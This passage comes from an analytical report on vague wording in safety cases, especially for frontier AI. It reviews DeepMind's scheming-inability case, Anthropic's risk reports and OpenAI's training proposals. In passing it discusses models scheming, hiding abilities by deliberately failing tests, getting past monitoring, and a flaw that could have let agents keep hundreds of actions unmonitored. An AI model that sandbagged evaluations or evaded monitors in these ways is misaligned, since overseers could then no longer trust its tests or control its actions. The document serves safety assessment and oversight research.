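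The act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities. Those with especially strong capabilities may pose "systemic risk", and the act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce those risks. The act exempts some openly released models from other duties, but not from these. So the legislators thought that some risks come with the model itself, although the preamble also lists access to tools, the method of release and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on systemic risk.

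Developers of general-purpose models must also document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. This resembles the supplier's half of a safety contract. But while an engineer can compare the number given for a loader's angle sensor with the contract, a hospital told that a model "may be unreliable on medical questions" still has to find out how unreliable it is, and on which questions.

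### The same model with new tools, memory or instructions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from its instructions, retrieved documents, tools and the way people work with it, because these strongly shape its behaviour. *AI Safety* distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight.

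The shop's refund agent shows how large these effects can be. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 requests a year and the model accepts 1 in 100. The figures are invented, and the model's weights are the same in every row.

| The system around the model | Fraudulent refunds a year |
|---|---|
| The model recommends, and a clerk catches nine in ten of its mistakes | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 |
| The model gets a tool that pays refunds directly | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
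| It also gets a memory and trusts customers it has paid before, so each successful fraudster collects four more times | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| The shop adds the instruction "when in doubt, refund", and the model accepts 1 in 20 | 1,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 250 |

Testing the model as an adviser would give the shop an accurate error rate for the first three rows, where the number of fraudulent refunds rises from 1 to 50. In the last row, that error rate is out of date, even though nobody has retrained the model.

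Many companies build on a model that another company maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that updates may happen outside their control. After such an update, a company's tools, memory and instructions are the same, and the model's name may be too, but the network is no longer the one the company tested.

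## Changes of meaning in safety cases for frontier AI

Few public arguments for deploying a frontier AI model (one of the most advanced of its time) are explicit enough for outsiders to check step by step. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one exception, a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025). Six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Both the subject of the safety case's claim and the property claimed change during the argument, and the review contains a similar slip.

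An AI system is *scheming* if it hides its true abilities and aims and covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. This definition roughly follows Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024). *Stealth* is the ability to act without being noticed by the people or programs that oversee the system. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more.

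### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is hard to prove that a model is not *misaligned*, which means having aims its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing that even if the model's aims are bad, it lacks the skills to do severe harm. In 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI institute, explained that such *inability* arguments were enough for the time being because existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Developers could therefore rely on capability tests.

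Write H for "the model causes severe harm", S for "the model has top human-level stealth" and A for "the model has basic situational awareness". The argument is

if H, then S and A;

not S, or not A;

so not H.

This is valid. If a thief needs both a key and a code to open a vault, lacking either one is enough to keep the thief out.

For the stealth part of the first premise, Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do either. For the situational awareness part, they cite expert consensus. The second premise depends on *proxy tasks*, exercises that stand in for the real ability. Phuong and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the situational awareness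 tasks.

The reviewers object to the "or" and want the developer to show that the model lacks both abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking one is enough to prevent it, so their objection is partly to the first premise. They think a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do severe harm if somebody puts the relevant information in its instructions.

The "or" can also make the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose engineers are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But a model could have both and hide them by deliberately doing badly on every test. If there is a 10% chance that it has done so, and the remaining doubts are independent, the figure falls to about 0.89. The same problem arises when two shutdown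 channels run the same faulty program.

### Two meanings of "could not"

In their abstract, Phuong and colleagues call the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Their diagram omits "almost certainly", and its top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", which "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

Although nobody will take "could not" to mean a mathematical proof, the missing "almost certainly" matters when a company makes the same judgement repeatedly, because a manager who reads only "could not" has no reason to calculate the combined risk of error. If "almost certainly" means 99% and the company clears 20 models in this way, the chance that at least one judgement is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, assuming independent errors.

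"Could not" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean either that the model lacks the skill to do harm or that its overseers can stop it. The reviewers noticed that the text describes an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which belongs to a *control* argument. The claim therefore depends on the model not being stealthy enough to get past a certain level of oversight. If the company later cuts back on oversight, the claim can become false even though the model has learned nothing new.

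The reviewers also call "even if misaligned" untestable. That seems too strong, since researchers can train a copy of a model to pursue a hidden goal and see how well it succeeds, as Marks and colleagues did for their auditing exercise. Such a test would be imperfect but would provide some evidence about what a misaligned version could do.

### What counts as severe harm

Throughout the paper, Phuong and colleagues limit their argument to severe harm "via scheming". The top-level claim in the diagram has no such limit, so it also covers harm that a misaligned model does openly. For example, training may teach a model a goal that only resembles the intended one, and the model may then pursue that goal openly. Ngo and colleagues, whom Phuong and colleagues cite on situational awareness, also discuss failures of this type. These failures don't require situational awareness, so a model could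 fail every awareness task and still cause harm in this way.

This difference was apparently deliberate. After Google DeepMind clarified the claim, the reviewers understood it to assume that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The missing premise is then that *overseers will stop any severe harm that the model does not hide*. This is reasonable, because harm is easier to catch when it isn't hidden, but it needs its own evidence, which the tests of stealth and situational awareness don't provide.

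The diagram also contains the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, supported by "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

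Whether these are counterexamples depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which Phuong and colleagues don't define. In another paper from 2025, Google DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

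| Definition of severe harm | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: significantly harms humanity | Surely not | Debatable |
| The reviewers: more than $1 billion in losses | No | Yes |
| OpenAI: hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Not on the reviewers' figure |

So the Knight Capital case is not severe harm even by the reviewers' own definition. They use an example of lesser harm to argue against a claim about severe harm, which is the kind of mistake they were looking for in the safety case. The CrowdStrike example does meet their definition.

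The claim in the diagram isn't limited to sabotage, so CrowdStrike is relevant to it even though CrowdStrike was an accident and Phuong and colleagues had sabotage in mind. The accident is also some evidence about sabotage, because if a harmful change can get past reviewers by accident, somebody might be able to get a similar change past them on purpose.

### The language model and the deployment

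The top-level claim is about a deployment, but the paper never fills in the placeholders "X" and "Y". The evidence comes from particular models, and the paper describes the setting only as internal deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether this meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Gmail and Android. The same model could have very different opportunities to do harm in the two settings.

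To work out what the claim should cover, the reviewers drew up their own model of a deployment, with eleven components:

- **People:** those who set the tasks, and those who review the results and can intervene.
- **Software around the model:** the program that runs it as an agent, the part that assembles its instructions and background information, and its memory.
- **The language model itself.**
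- **Controls and tools:** access rules, the gateway to tools, safety monitors, logs, and a procedure for handling incidents.

The reviewers conclude that Google DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. This is slightly overstated, because in the awareness tasks the model worked as an agent on a computer and could edit files. Elsewhere they write more carefully that the evaluations "mainly" test the model in isolation. Either way, the tests did not use the memory, instructions and tools that the company's staff would give the model.

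The difference matters especially for situational awareness. A deployed model's instructions may describe where it is running, and its memory may hold facts from earlier sessions, while the tests mostly covered a single session. A model that seemed to know little about its situation during testing may therefore know much more once deployed.

The subject of the safety claim also changes over time. Phuong and colleagues extend their conclusion to immediate successors of the tested models within four months, but give no measurable criteria for when the conclusion stops holding. Their argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company has good commercial reasons to improve some of them. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers, but may also be better at scheming.

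### From failed tasks to a missing ability

The eleven awareness tasks provide fewer than eleven separate pieces of evidence, and the reviewers count about three distinct tests among them. Nine tasks require the model to realise that it can't finish a job unless it changes a configuration file. Another involves repairing a broken tool, and the last involves finding information in logs.

The reviewers find two of the five stealth tasks informative, one about covering up traces and one about getting past a monitoring program. A model may fail the long strategic task because of bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The other two provide little evidence about stealth specifically. In one of them, Google DeepMind's own results show models swaying people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. This is not reassuring, although it may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

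The reviewers then judged how strongly the results support each claim:

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability it would need to do severe harm | Weak | Weak |

The first two rows are about the tests, and the last is about what the model could do in a deployment. "The model can't do it" may mean either, so a reader can easily treat support for the narrow claim as support for the broad one.

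The reviewers asked how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails the stealth tasks with probability 0.9 if it lacks the skills they test, and with probability 0.3 if it has them. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model lacks those skills should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident after seeing it fail. The same failure is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the model lacks stealth in a real deployment. A model that would be stealthy with better tools might still fail these tasks with probability 0.7, in which case confidence in the broader claim would rise from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

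These figures are invented. The reviewers give no numbers because they consider the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related, so their "moderate" and "weak" are the judgements of a few informed people rather than measurements. They found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its output directly useful.

### What the reviewers added

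The reviewers spent four person-months in total on the project, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read the paper separately and noted their doubts, then checked each step of the argument, weighed the evidence and wrote three counterarguments. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was *not* safe, so readers can expect a list of objections rather than a balanced verdict.

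The review lists 20 defeaters and marks 10 as "already noted" by Google DeepMind. Phuong and colleagues had pointed out, for example, that a model may act faster than its overseers, that companies may have economic reasons to oversee AI less closely than human staff, and that the human results they used for comparison were few and noisy. They also recognised that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

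The original authors mostly questioned the tests and the oversight. The reviewers added that the top-level claim was too broad and that the tests left out most of the deployed system. This difference may have arisen because people who know what they meant by "could not cause severe harm" read their own diagram with that meaning in mind, while an outsider has only the words.

Google DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review contains no reply from the company, but it reports that the original authors considered their defeaters important and still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers respond that the authors should have estimated the remaining risks and explained why they were acceptable.

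It is fair to ask whether the safety case could support a deployment decision, because Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model to the public. The paper could be defended as research that should not be held to that standard, and the reviewers admit that they could not tell whether it was research or the basis for a deployment decision. They also praise the paper for being unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Their review came out eleven months after the paper, long after the four months it allowed for successor models had ended.

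### Anthropic's claims about very low risk

A short definition can prevent some of these problems. In a footnote to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a "safe enough" system as one that "does not pose unacceptable risk". They also define "development" and "deployment", but then write that they primarily had *internal* deployment in mind, although safety cases may also inform *internal* deployment decisions. One "internal" was presumably meant to be "external".

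Anthropic states the conclusions of its risk reports in terms of risk, as the engineering standards do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that this conclusion covers internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic also extends it to future models, but only within a stated scope. Readers therefore know which models and uses the claim covers, though they still have to decide whether a "very low" risk is low enough.

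A well-stated conclusion can still lack supporting evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development in any domain. Part of its evidence was a survey about internal use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options.

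The argument infers what the model can do from a staff survey, then infers the risk of a catastrophe from what the model can do. Earlier METR research weakens the first inference because it showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The second inference is incomplete because, as METR points out, AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and this could also add to the danger. If a survey asked whether the model could replace a researcher, staff could all truthfully answer "no" even while it doubled the speed of their work.

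In its summary, Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a small survey. Suppose a company picks ten employees at random, nine say that the model can't do a certain job, and one doesn't reply. It would be false to report that all ten said no, even though nobody said yes. Even the nine answers are compatible with about 28% of all staff thinking that the model can do the job, since nine randomly chosen employees would then all say no about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05).

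METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. The lack of reports carries some weight because many people use the model and would have reasons to announce such a result. METR's evidence refers to "key domains" and the conclusion to "any domain", a small difference that matters only if automating a less important field could lead to a catastrophe.

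METR had access to material that the public did not, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had already seen. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, was more favourable about the presentation and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Outside review is not automatic, and the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested one for the company's August 2026 report but did not, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

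### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's proposal of 29 September 2026 is about how to argue that it is safe to *train* a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It explicitly excludes internal and external deployment. These limits specify the setting much more clearly than "deployment Y" does.

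The proposal has three parts. In alignment training, developers check the training tasks and avoid rewarding models for cheating. For containment, they keep models inside sandboxes (closed test environments) and repeatedly try to break out of them. For monitoring, they use alerts that can call a member of staff and pause a run automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to keep uneditable records of what agents do.

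The listed items are measures, while OpenAI describes a safety case as an argument about risk. As with other written rules, following them doesn't by itself make the risk low. Permanent records, for instance, help investigators after an incident but don't prevent it. OpenAI seems aware of this difference, since it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Thezvi welcomes the list, which also includes approval by senior leaders and an item on residual risk, but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

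*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to a given context, so a claim needs a setting as well as a property and a subject. The table compares these three elements and the evidence in the three documents.

| Document | Property claimed | Subject | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety case, 2025 | Could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned | "AI model X", with tests of specific models | Internal deployment, not described in detail | Five stealth tasks, eleven awareness tasks, and a comparison with human employees |
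| Anthropic's section on automated research, February 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research and development | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | Research and development in any domain | A survey about the use of models inside the company |
| OpenAI's proposal, September 2026 | None yet; a future safety case would make a claim about risk | A training run, with its sandboxes and monitors | Reinforcement learning only | Checks of training tasks, attempts to break containment, monitoring and records |

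Google DeepMind's argument is the easiest to follow step by step, but its subject is the least definite. Anthropic names its models and states its conclusion as a risk, and the meaning changes mainly between the survey and that conclusion. OpenAI keeps the setting fixed but had not yet made a claim to test.

By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment (OpenAI employees using the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a separate safety review before a model moves to the next stage. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Approval for research therefore doesn't carry over to employees' use, and the safety claim is about the model together with its safeguards.

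OpenAI had already seen why the stages need separate evidence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that evaluations should reflect the kinds of work a model does in real use and how long that work lasts.

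Claims about safeguards can also change meaning when they are shortened. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its *production* safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Shortening this to "OpenAI fixed the weaknesses" drops the word "production" and makes the company's statement look like a finding by the reviewers.

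## Defining terms and fixing what each claim says

A complete safety claim includes a property, a threshold, a subject and its version, an environment and use, a period, and a degree of confidence. Readers need to know these parts to notice when a word such as "production" has dropped out of a claim. "The system is safe" includes only a vague subject, so readers have to fill in the rest themselves.

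### From "the system is safe" to a claim someone can check

In an invented example, a hospital wants to make this claim about a language model that reads prescriptions and suggests a rate for the infusion pump. The safety manager can add the missing parts one at a time.

| Part | What the safety manager adds | What readers might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Patients rarely get a tenfold overdose because of a wrong rate | No patient comes to any harm |
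| Threshold | On average, at most 0.1 such overdoses a year | None, or fewer than before |
| Subject and version | Release 3.1 of the model with its instructions, its filter and the drug database of 1 March, and version 4.2 of the pump's software | Whatever the ward happens to be using |
| Environment and use | One adult ward, up to 20,000 entries a year, and a nurse who checks every suggested rate | Any ward, including a neonatal unit |
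| Period | One year from 1 April, or until somebody changes a listed version | The pump's whole life |
| Confidence | 95% | Certainty |

The full claim is long, but people can now check whether it is true. At 20,000 entries a year, 0.1 overdoses a year equals five per million entries. On a ward with 60,000 entries a year, the system could keep to five per million and still cause 0.3 overdoses a year, so it matters whether the threshold is per year or per entry.

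The period matters just as much. If overdoses occur independently at an average of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.10 in one year, and 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63 in ten years.

If a manager takes "safe" to mean that the pump will never give anyone a tenfold overdose, that belief will probably turn out to be false within the decade, even if the system meets its threshold throughout.

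The 95% refers to the average rate, so a single overdose in May doesn't refute the claim. Two overdoses in the same year would be strong evidence against it, because at a rate of 0.1 a year that happens only about once in 200 years.

### Where a safety case keeps its definitions

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a writer can attach a *context element* to a claim. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues describe it in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* as a racetrack-shaped bubble, joined to the claim by an arrow with a hollow head. The hospital could use one to state that "acceptably safe" means at most 0.1 tenfold overdoses a year. Software can check that the arrow connects permitted types of element, but it does not analyse the text inside them.

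The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG), is meant to let different tools exchange assurance cases. It has a separate part for terminology, which contains categories, expressions and terms. In a draft of version 2.3, an element's description can point to an entry in that part. If ten claims contain the word "safe" and each points to an entry, software could show whether they all use the same one. But the pointer is optional, and a writer in a hurry will leave it out.

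A glossary is a list of definitions, while an ontology also records how the terms relate, for example that a pump has software and that software can have faults. Denney, Naylor and Pai proposed labelling GSN elements with terms from an ontology, according to Graydon. An engineer could then search for only the hazards with a remote likelihood and a catastrophic severity. Graydon objects that they don't show this is worth the effort compared with an ordinary text search.

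If every claim had one label for its property and another for its subject, software could find possible equivocation by listing each step where a label changes, which a text search can't do. A reviewer would still have to judge whether each listed step is justified.

### When a definition at the top doesn't reach the bottom

Suppose the hospital attaches its definition of "acceptably safe" to the top-level claim. Three levels down, somebody has copied the claim "the dosing software is safe" from the supplier's test report. The diagram doesn't show whether the hospital's definition applies to that claim. If it does, the supplier's bench tests don't support the claim. If it doesn't, nobody has defined "safe" as the claim uses it.

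Applying the top-level definition everywhere can also give the wrong answer. Say that the argument covers five causes of overdose and has a subclaim for each: "the risk from this cause is acceptably safe". If each subclaim inherits the threshold of 0.1 a year, all five can be true while the total is

5 × 0.1 = 0.5 overdoses a year.

The hospital has to divide the overall limit of 0.1 among the causes, so each subclaim needs its own number. If it later lowers the limit to 0.05, it also has to change those numbers and check whether the old evidence supports the new ones.

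The simplest remedy is to keep "safe" out of the lower claims and write "the software meets requirements 1 to 40" or "the tests found no faults". Sentences like these also keep their meaning when somebody copies them into another document.

The GSN standard has a four-stage review that should catch undefined terms. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) summarise the stages as understanding the argument, checking its syntax, checking that it is complete and unambiguous, and then trying to defeat it. When checking for ambiguity, reviewers also look for documents that explain each context element. But in a large safety case, reviewers can spend so much effort working out what the argument is that they comment mainly on its presentation.

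### "Acceptably safe" as a placeholder in AI safety cases

Definitions are particularly unsettled in AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which reviews 112 studies collected up to August 2025, warns that what one team calls a "robustness claim" may mean something quite different to another. It defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object, and sorts claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based ones. The hospital's assertion-based claim might be that the system is acceptably safe, its constraint-based claim that the filter blocks any rate above a drug's maximum, and its capability-based claim that the model cannot change the pump's settings itself. A claim may belong to more than one type.

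In the proposed template, a top-level claim leads to subclaims that set out what the developer has to show in a specific operating context. "Acceptably safe" is a placeholder, and the subclaims explain what it means for the system in question. This is sensible because no single definition could suit both a chatbot and an infusion pump. But the phrase also needs a meaning of its own, such as a limit on risk, so that a reviewer can ask whether the subclaims are enough. Leaving it without one is dangerous, because a hospital that overlooked air bubbles in the line could truthfully call its pump "acceptably safe" after controlling only the hazards it had considered.

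The limit is often set by comparison. Many developers evaluate an AI system against people or older systems that nobody formally certified, and conclude that it is no worse. "Safe compared with what we had" and "safe enough" need different words, because a system can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Suppose the ward had two tenfold overdoses a year before it got the model. A model that causes 1.9 a year is better than the old arrangement, but that rate is nineteen times the hospital's limit of 0.1.

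### One Chinese word for safety and security

English has separate words for safety and security, but engineers usually translate both into Chinese as *anquan*. Zhao illustrates the difference with the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. With the usual translation, its Chinese name wouldn't have to change.

Zhao adopts Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding people and buildings, for security.

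The main example is a self-driving car whose safety case claims that every identified hazard has a countermeasure. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that alters the car's perception settings. This security threat defeats the safety claim. If the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security problems, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never request a threat model or evidence about the signature check.

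Zhao expects three objections:

- **The old names are fixed in laws and standards.** Zhao would keep those official names and add the new term in a note when an author first uses them.
- ***Anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term.** Neither did "firewall" or "sandbox" once.
- **Safety and security are intertwined anyway.** Zhao replies that people can study how two things affect each other only if they can tell them apart.

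The last reply is convincing. The claim that poor security can undermine a safety argument is hard even to state if the sentence reads "*anquan* affects the *anquan* argument".

Zhao reports no trial of whether the new word would help reviewers find more problems, so that benefit is still a guess. Someone could test it at low cost by giving two groups of Chinese engineers the same safety case, using one word for both safety and security in one version and separate words in the other, and counting how many in each group ask for a threat model. Having separate words doesn't always prevent equivocation. Every writer of the pump argument had both "safety" and "security" available in English and still used "safe" for three different properties.

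### What formal logic can catch

One way to force people to separate the meanings is to replace words with symbols and let a proof checker test each step. If all the claims about the pump use one predicate, the argument is

safe(software);

if safe(software), then safe(pump);

so safe(pump).

A proof checker accepts this. Now write down what the evidence shows and what the rule about the pump requires:

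meets_requirements(software);

if low_risk(software), then low_risk(pump);

so low_risk(pump).

The checker rejects this version because nothing in it connects meeting requirements to low risk. But as the Desert Bank example showed, the checker can't detect a change of meaning when the same symbol is used for both meanings.

Type checking may catch a few more errors. Matsuno and Taguchi want each placeholder in a reusable argument to accept only certain kinds of entry, so that nobody can fill in "System X" with "Railway hazards". Similarly, if "overdoses per year" is defined to apply only to wards, a tool could reject a claim about the overdoses per year of software. It would still allow someone to replace an adult ward with a neonatal one, since both are wards.

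To find out whether such methods are worthwhile, Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety, security and similar arguments, and found 20 papers. Eleven suggested putting an argument's content into symbolic logic, and six claimed or implied that checking by machine would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None had substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one tried to show that the problem existed. It cited the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in real safety cases, but Graydon points out that none of the kinds they found is strictly a fault of logical form, which is what a proof checker detects.

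Graydon chose the survey's papers alone, looked at only the first 60 results where a search returned many, and found nothing newer than 2014. The survey therefore shows only that advocates of formalisation hadn't yet shown that it works, not that it fails.

Rushby is the most prominent of those advocates and, by Graydon's account, the most candid, since he calls the benefit a hypothesis that needs testing. He argues that machines should check whatever logic they can, so that experts have time for the judgements only people can make. Theorem provers have found subtle flaws in his own proofs, which suggests that careful people miss them. He also wants reviewers to experiment with an argument, for example by removing an assumption and seeing where the proof fails.

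Haley and colleagues give a reason more relevant to equivocation. They prove formally that a system meets its security requirements, then support the proof's premises with ordinary written arguments. They say that writing the proof first reveals which facts about the world the argument depends on. In the pump argument, whoever wrote the proof would have to decide whether "safe" gets one symbol or two. Some of Haley's industrial partners, though, saw no use in the proof and wanted to go straight to the written arguments.

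The partners may have been right, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors also need to read a safety case, and many of them can't read formal logic. Graydon warns that formalisation could make systems less safe if their difficulty reading it leads to more mistakes than the proof checker finds. A nurse can object to "software that meets its requirements keeps the risk of overdoses low", but probably not to the same claim written in symbols. Formal definitions can also be wrong. One GSN grammar in the survey forbids a claim from directly supporting another claim, although GSN explicitly allows it.

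A sensible compromise is to give each property in a few critical steps its own symbol, identify the missing premises, and write them in plain language.

### Software that looks for fallacies

Yuan and colleagues designed software to detect fallacies, taking their vocabulary from one document, the preliminary safety case for European airspace. They list the interchangeable use of "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" as a typical misuse of language, and give each property its own predicate to prevent it. But separate predicates don't detect an equivocation in an existing safety case, because somebody still has to translate each sentence into predicates, and a translator who misreads "safe" will choose the wrong one.

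Some of their other checks are more useful, because they look at the form of a step:

- **A dropped condition.** The software should reject a step from "the system is safe under condition 1" to "the system is safe". This would catch a claim about one ward that turns into a claim about every ward.
- **Parts and wholes.** If an argument goes from safe parts to a safe system, the software looks for a premise that the parts don't interact. It can tell whether the premise is there, but not whether it is true.

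The software's check on standards, at least as described, misses a change of property. Given an argument that a system is safe because its development process meets a standard, the software checks whether that standard is the right one for the field. If it is, the software apparently accepts the step from compliance to safety.

Yuan and colleagues built their method into an existing review tool but admit that they haven't adequately evaluated it. They suggest running it on the cases that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, to see whether it finds the same fallacies. That would be a good test, although the document for the airspace case also supplied the vocabulary.

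### Language models as reviewers

A language model can process the sentences without anyone translating them first. Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about a notation for recording doubts about an argument. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40, with the best result on questions about structure (1.125) and the worst on questions about meaning (1.78). The model did not review a real safety case in this test.

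Yu and colleagues did give models real cases. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases against each of the four GSN review criteria. With three styles of instruction and five runs of each, this produced

4 models × 4 cases × 4 criteria × 3 styles × 5 runs = 960 reviews.

One co-author rated all of them for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, using guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. Reviews were better when the instructions spelled out the steps, and DeepSeek-R1 did best overall.

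Yu and colleagues include "identification of ambiguous goals" among the things all four models can do. But the researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate what share of the flaws the models found. Neither study measured how often a model detects a change in a word's meaning.

The ratings for the criterion that includes ambiguity are not encouraging. With step-by-step instructions, average usefulness on it ranged from 2.9 to 3.95, where 1 is totally useful and 5 is not useful. For syntax, the range was 1.55 to 3.5. The models also gave each case a score of their own, and on the ambiguity criterion they agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict, whatever the instructions. (With only four cases, that is a rough measure.)

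Part of the trouble was that the models' output included complaints about outside documents they hadn't been given. Such documents often define what "safe" means in a claim, so a hospital that tries this should give the model the glossary and the supplier's test report as well as the diagram.

One mistake in the study closely resembles an equivocation. The safety case for a painkiller pump used the label G3 for two different claims, one about overdosing and one about underdosing. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence, although one had plenty. Yu and colleagues think the duplicate label caused the error. In another review of the same document, GPT-4.1 found all the duplicated labels.

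These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. A direct test would be to take sound arguments, replace some of the exact terms with "safe" so that the meaning shifts, and count how many shifts a model finds. The test should count false alarms too. Suppose that a safety case has 200 steps, 4 of which equivocate, and that a model flags 80% of the bad steps and 10% of the good ones. It will flag

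4 × 0.8 + 196 × 0.1 = 3.2 + 19.6 = 22.8 steps,

and only about one in seven of them will be a real problem. That may still be a good deal for a reviewer who would otherwise have to study all 200, provided that nobody treats the unflagged steps as cleared.

### The cost of strict definitions

Engineers can object that this work takes time they could spend on the pump. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If it contained 1,000 claims and each took 15 minutes to rewrite, the job would take 250 hours, and engineers would have to repeat some of it after every change.

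Most claims don't need to be rewritten. "The alarm sounds within two seconds", for example, is clear enough in its context. The top-level claim does need rewriting, as does any claim that contains "safe" or that one team takes from another team's document. If there are 60 such claims, rewriting them takes 15 hours, which is little compared with the time spent running tests that turn out to support the wrong claim.

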